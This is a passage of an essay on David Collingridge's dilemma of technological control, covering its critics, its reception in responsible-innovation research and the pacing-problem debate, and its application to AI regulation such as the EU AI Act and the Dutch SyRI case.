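Croy's own proposal is more modest. When people know very little, they should develop a varied set of technologies and make sure that some can be corrected, and they can then concentrate on the better ones as they learn more. He applies this to computers in teaching, where he prefers programs that support teachers' decisions to "expert systems" that make them, because he thinks human teachers adapt better to surprises. He made that judgement in 1996 and limited it to computers that do not match human judgement and learning. He argues partly from known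 risks of automation and partly from a comparison of the two kinds of system, much as Collingridge recommended.

### Lindblom, and who benefits from inflexibility

Collingridge found a political counterpart to his method in the work of Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who defended "muddling through". Genus and Stirling explain that under Lindblom's incrementalism, policymakers make relatively small changes to what already exists, and the groups likely to be affected keep adjusting to one another, which helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. The psychologist Michael Smithson, quoted in the blog post *can we make good decisions under ignorance* (2011), credits Lindblom with preferring "incremental and corrigible changes over large and irreversible ones".

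In *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), Collingridge tested this theory on nuclear power and found that it failed, because nobody can introduce a nuclear fuel cycle in small steps. He kept the theory and rejected the technology, arguing that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally and should stop research on the breeder reactor.

Brian Martin, who reviewed the book in 1984, thought Collingridge relied too much on reason. Collingridge seemed to assume that policymakers would avoid inflexible technologies once they understood the problem. Martin argued that the features that made nuclear power inflexible had helped attract states to it. Large, expensive stations suited central control, and the need for specialists meant continuing work for nuclear experts and administrators.

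Martin's review is too short to prove what governments wanted, but the objection does not depend on any secret motive. In the power station example, a company that can pass the wasted 400 on to its customers has little reason to pay an extra 200 to avoid it. The people who choose a technology often do not bear its error cost, so they may not be interested in a method for reducing it.

Collingridge was aware of this. Genus and Stirling cite his hope, in the preface to *Critical Decision Making*, that his approach would help people criticise the institutions that produce inflexible technologies. They conclude that governments should stop favouring particular technologies with subsidies and tax allowances. They also find that he gives no guidance on how to bring excluded groups into a decision or ensure they have any influence over it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review about control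 over AI systems, fills part of this gap by treating corrigibility as a capacity of institutions. Critics need a way to put evidence on record and reach a responsible authority, which must give a reasoned reply and have the practical power to change course. A technology that engineers could alter in a week is not corrigible in this sense if nobody with authority has to consider the critics' evidence.

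### Urgent problems

Small steps may be too slow for some problems. Croy mentions the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS as cases where a less flexible approach could be at least as reasonable. Genus and Stirling raise the same difficulty about climate change, which seems to require rapid, very broad changes. They reply that many small steps can add up to radical change, but they accept that the tension remains.

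A country can build small units quickly by building many at once, but this gives up some of their flexibility. If the power company orders all ten units in the first year, it has nothing left to cancel in year four, and it cannot learn from faults in the first units before ordering the rest.

Delay also has an error cost, which people can easily overlook when they think only about the new technology. A government that waits for a more flexible source of energy keeps burning coal and oil, and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options". Applied consistently, his method would also consider how easily the consequences of waiting could be reversed. For climate change, this may favour a large and rather inflexible investment.

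### Harms that flexible design cannot prevent

De Jong doubts that flexible design is enough, even when there is time for it. She argues that in practice flexibility often means only periodic evaluation, in which people review a technology without being able to change it much. She adds that some harms come from what a technology is for. A large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, could break security protocols now in use. Making it more adaptable would not remove that danger.

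Collingridge could answer that the flexibility belongs in the encryption. If banks and governments can replace encryption methods quickly, they can respond when somebody finds a way to break one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers in 2024, so users can switch before a quantum computer can break the old methods. But this defence depends on a prediction. The agency had a reason to start because mathematicians had worked out decades earlier what a quantum computer could do to existing encryption.

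Even a quick replacement protects only future messages. Someone who has already copied encrypted files can keep them until a machine can decrypt them, and the owners cannot take the copies back. If a secret must be kept for thirty years, it may be too late to correct the decision by the time anyone can observe the mistake.

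## How the book was received and became "the Collingridge dilemma"

Collingridge spent most of *The Social Control of Technology* on ways to keep decisions correctable. Most later readers took up the dilemma but paid much less attention to his solution.

### Early readers

Richard Worthington reviewed the book in the *American Political Science Review* in 1982. Ron Johnston criticised Collingridge in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984, and the journal published Collingridge's reply in 1985. According to Genus and Stirling, Johnston read Collingridge as an "externalist", someone who separates technology too sharply from society. In this view, engineers produce a device, the device affects society from outside, and people then try to control it. Social constructivists, who were gaining ground at the time, held that social and cultural forces shape the device from the start.

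Collingridge answered that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this somewhat defensive, but they point out that he linked inflexible technologies to the closed dealings between policymakers and large firms that promote them.

The book gives some support to both men. When Collingridge states the dilemma, he writes of a technology and its "social consequences", as if one simply caused the other. But entrenchment consists largely of firms and officials adjusting to a technology, and the hedging circle depends on planners' forecasts and consumers' habits. Johnston's criticism therefore applies much more to the famous statement of the dilemma than to the chapters behind it. It also raises doubt about the claim that change is easy early on. In 1921 alcohol was a chemically workable way for General Motors to stop engine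 knock, but the company was trying to catch up with Ford and alcohol was expensive. If commercial interests narrow the choice before a product reaches the market, change may be harder even at the early stage than Collingridge supposed.

Kiran (2012), who studied telecare in Dutch homes, made a similar objection. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought the choice between acting early, when designers are still at work, and acting late, when the product is in use, was too simple. He wanted people from several disciplines to work out a device's function and meaning while it was still developing. This approach suits telecare, where much depends on how patients and nurses use the equipment, but it would have helped less with leaded petrol, which harmed people regardless of how they understood it.

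In 1996 Croy remarked that Collingridge's views, which he considered philosophically sophisticated, had received more attention from social and political scientists than from philosophers. This may have affected which parts of the book readers tested. Collingridge's remedy depends on claims about rational choice under ignorance, and Croy published his objection about the cost of flexibility sixteen years after the book.

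### How the dilemma got its name

Collingridge wrote of the "dilemma of control", and Croy still used that name in 1996. Writers had named it after Collingridge by 2010, when Liebert and Schmidt put "Collingridge's dilemma" in the title of their article. The German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE) now has an entry called *Collingridge dilemma*, which recommends their article as a "more recent defense of Collingridge's approach". That description is generous, because Liebert and Schmidt question the assumptions behind the dilemma and find Collingridge's remedy too demanding.

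The dilemma became a standard reference in technology assessment, even though Collingridge had argued that assessors could not make the forecasts their work required. It also spread to other fields. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson calls it the best-known statement of the tension between knowledge and control.

The sentence on page 11, about change being easy when nobody can foresee the need for it, has been quoted especially widely. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov quoted it in *This Explains Everything* (2013), a collection for general readers, and it has since appeared in writing both for and against AI regulation. But it is less carefully worded than the version on page 19, and easier to refute.

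### Responsible innovation

The dilemma's largest new audience was in responsible innovation, a research-policy movement that grew quickly in the 2010s. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible research and innovation*, list "continuing angst" about the dilemma among the pressures behind the movement, citing Collingridge and a 2008 report from Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. They describe policymakers who were beginning to doubt the old bargain in which society gave scientists freedom and expected useful results in return. These policymakers also doubted that regulating risks was enough to govern innovation.

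In 2013 the same three researchers published a framework for responsible innovation. According to Genus and Stirling, the movement's proponents ask innovators to anticipate possible effects, bring in people with other points of view, reflect on their own purposes and assumptions, and respond to what they learn. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme running through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020.

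Responding in this sense means being able to "change shape or direction" as values and circumstances change. This is close to Collingridge's corrigibility, but he also asked how long a correction would take and how much it would cost. A research council may be willing to respond to criticism and still find, six years into building a power station, that finishing it is the cheapest option left.

Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. They name ten works that invoke the dilemma and three that discuss corrigibility. These works are examples, and they did not draw a sample or count citations, so the lists don't show how common the neglect is. Their more specific claims about what writers leave out are easier to check.

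Writers on responsible innovation discuss entrenchment, often calling it "lock-in", but tend to pass over other obstacles to control that Collingridge identified: competition, dogmatism among experts and the disadvantages of large scale. They also concentrate on emerging technologies. Collingridge wanted people to keep examining established ones too, for as long as debate was possible, and accepted that this might sometimes mean reversing a deep commitment.

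The history of leaded petrol suggests that this second omission matters. At the Surgeon General's conference of 1925, officials did some of what the movement recommends by inviting a critic, who described the danger before most drivers had bought the fuel. But the government left the follow-up to the companies selling the additive, and it failed. Better anticipation would hardly have helped, because people already had an accurate warning.

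Collingridge's account of experts has also been neglected. He wanted a model of expertise "which can accommodate the fact that experts can be expected to disagree" (p. 191), and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates. In chapter 12 he suggests that opposing experts might move closer by appealing to background values. Genus and Stirling reply that people can dispute those values too, but they share his suspicion of easy agreement. They think responsible innovators should explore disagreements instead of trying to engineer consensus.

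Collingridge went further in *The Management of Scale* (1992), where he wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". This would make it harder to launch a dangerous technology, but it could also make it harder to remove one. In the 1970s Ethyl and DuPont went to court to fight the limits on lead, and lost. A veto would have let them block the limits. If the groups that profit from a technology keep their veto after the technology becomes entrenched, the rule works against corrigibility.

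Genus and Stirling also blame the movement's sponsors. They argue that European policymakers tend to treat all innovation as good, start with a technology that powerful interests already favour, and then look for problems it might solve. Consultation then helps to decide how to introduce the technology, but the more important decision was whether to choose it over the alternatives. Collingridge's advice to keep options open applies directly to that decision.

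The movement's proponents respond that they anticipate by exploring possibilities, without claiming to predict, so they are not simply attempting what Collingridge thought hopeless. Genus and Stirling have also added to his ideas. Their "Collingridge qualities" are inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. Flexibility and reversibility come directly from his rules for decisions, but inclusion owes much more to later work on public participation.

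### The pacing problem

Some writers on technology law connect the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the claim that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, does so in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), published on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that aims to keep politicians away from technology. He takes his account of the problem from Larry Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), which holds that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Thierer adds that people soon come to expect ever better tools and that governments have become less able to adapt.

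Thierer calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more emphasis on its social causes and an implied solution of controlling technologies while they are young.

The first part of this is mistaken. A parliament that could pass any law in a day would have no pacing problem. In 1908 it still would not have known to ban an additive that refiners began using in the 1920s. In 1980 it could have passed a law against the harms of the car overnight, but people would still have needed years to replace the cars, roads and suburbs built in the meantime.

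The dilemma does not require rapid change, though rapid change can make it worse because people come to depend on a technology sooner. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest instance of his dilemma, is one of the slowest technologies. British legislators had well over a decade to think about Dungeness B between the order and the first electricity, but the extra time did not make the station any easier to change.

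Thierer writes that many scholars would prefer to solve the dilemma with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that nobody should be free to introduce an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. Collingridge could not have accepted this principle. As a fallibilist, he denied that anyone can fully justify a decision, so no developer could ever supply the proof, and the principle would forbid every innovation. He also held that people know too little at the early stage to justify control, which does not support imposing it then.

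A milder version of the principle fits the book better. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. This version brings forward K, the time when people know enough to act, by letting governments act on weaker evidence. A government could also make corrigible decisions, which push back C, the last time when people can act at a bearable cost.

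Thierer's reading is still partly right, though Collingridge's admirers may prefer to overlook this. By 1983 Collingridge wanted societies to avoid technologies that they could not introduce in small steps, and to stop research on the breeder reactor. This was control in advance, although he based it on the reactor's inflexibility and did not need to predict a particular harm. That distinction might not matter to an engineer whose project lost its funding.

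Thierer's criticism of the people who use the dilemma is stronger. He cites the legal scholar Nathan Cortez, who recommends "early regulatory interventions", and the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who thinks it better to manage a technology before it is "deeply entrenched". Thierer complains that such writers seldom explain what regulators should do at that stage. One reason they find it difficult is the prediction half of the dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on.

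Thierer concludes that society will adapt and "muddle through", as it has before. Collingridge drew on Charles Lindblom's method of muddling through, but thought it would work only with technologies that people can change in small steps. Thierer sees governments moving from formal legislation towards "soft law", such as guidance and voluntary standards. Officials can revise guidance easily, but this does not make the technology easier to change. For example, a regulator could have rewritten its advice on leaded petrol in a week without changing a single refinery.

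### Artificial intelligence

People were arguing for early control of AI well before chatbots became popular. Thierer quotes the lawyer John Frank Weaver, who urged governments in 2014 to regulate it "early and often". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses Collingridge more explicitly to defend the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter requirements on AI systems in fields such as employment, health care and education. Eguiluz and colleagues present the Act as an answer to the dilemma because it lets regulators intervene early enough to prevent harm and flexibly enough to leave room for innovation.

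Eguiluz and colleagues use both horns of the dilemma, and they notice that Collingridge did not think the problem insurmountable. But they credit him with favouring "proactive governance mechanisms that adapt to new evidence", which leaves out most of his remedy. He wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct quickly and cheaply, whereas Eguiluz and colleagues are mainly interested in whether the rules can adapt.

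The EU's AI Act contains something close to Collingridge's advice. As adopted in 2024, it gave every member state until August 2026 to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which developers test an AI system under official supervision before they sell it. The authorities can suspend or stop a test if they find a serious risk. This should reveal some mistakes while they are still easy to correct. But entrenchment usually begins after the sale, for example when a hospital trains its staff on a system and connects its records to it. To apply Collingridge's remedy fully, regulators would also have to consider how the hospital could replace that system five years later.

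Eguiluz and colleagues support their case with examples from older industries. In 1959 an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years the chance in the United States or the European Union has been about 1 in 29 million. Regulation clearly did not ruin aviation. However, the United States set up the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, decades after airlines began carrying passengers, so the example also suggests that control can still work when it comes late. Their other main example, the drug thalidomide, shows how much people can suffer before control arrives. American legislators required more rigorous trials of new drugs only after more than 10,000 babies had been born with severe physical abnormalities.

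The dilemma can support the opposite policy just as easily. Eguiluz and colleagues criticise the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Defenders of the plan could appeal to the prediction horn, since officials who do not know what harm a technology will do may well write the wrong rules. Eguiluz and colleagues stress the control horn, and fear that governments will wait until AI is too embedded to change. The dilemma cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can accept both horns and still disagree about which mistake would be worse. Collingridge's remedy at least lets them compare how easily people could reverse a bad rule with how easily they could reverse a bad AI system.

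*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) makes more use of that remedy, since it asks whether critics of an AI system can reach an authority with the power to change it. Eguiluz and colleagues describe a Dutch case that shows why this is important. The government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud until a court ruled in 2020 that it violated human rights, partly because it was not transparent. SyRI was fairly easy to remove once a court had examined it, but the people it investigated had found it very hard to learn how it worked.
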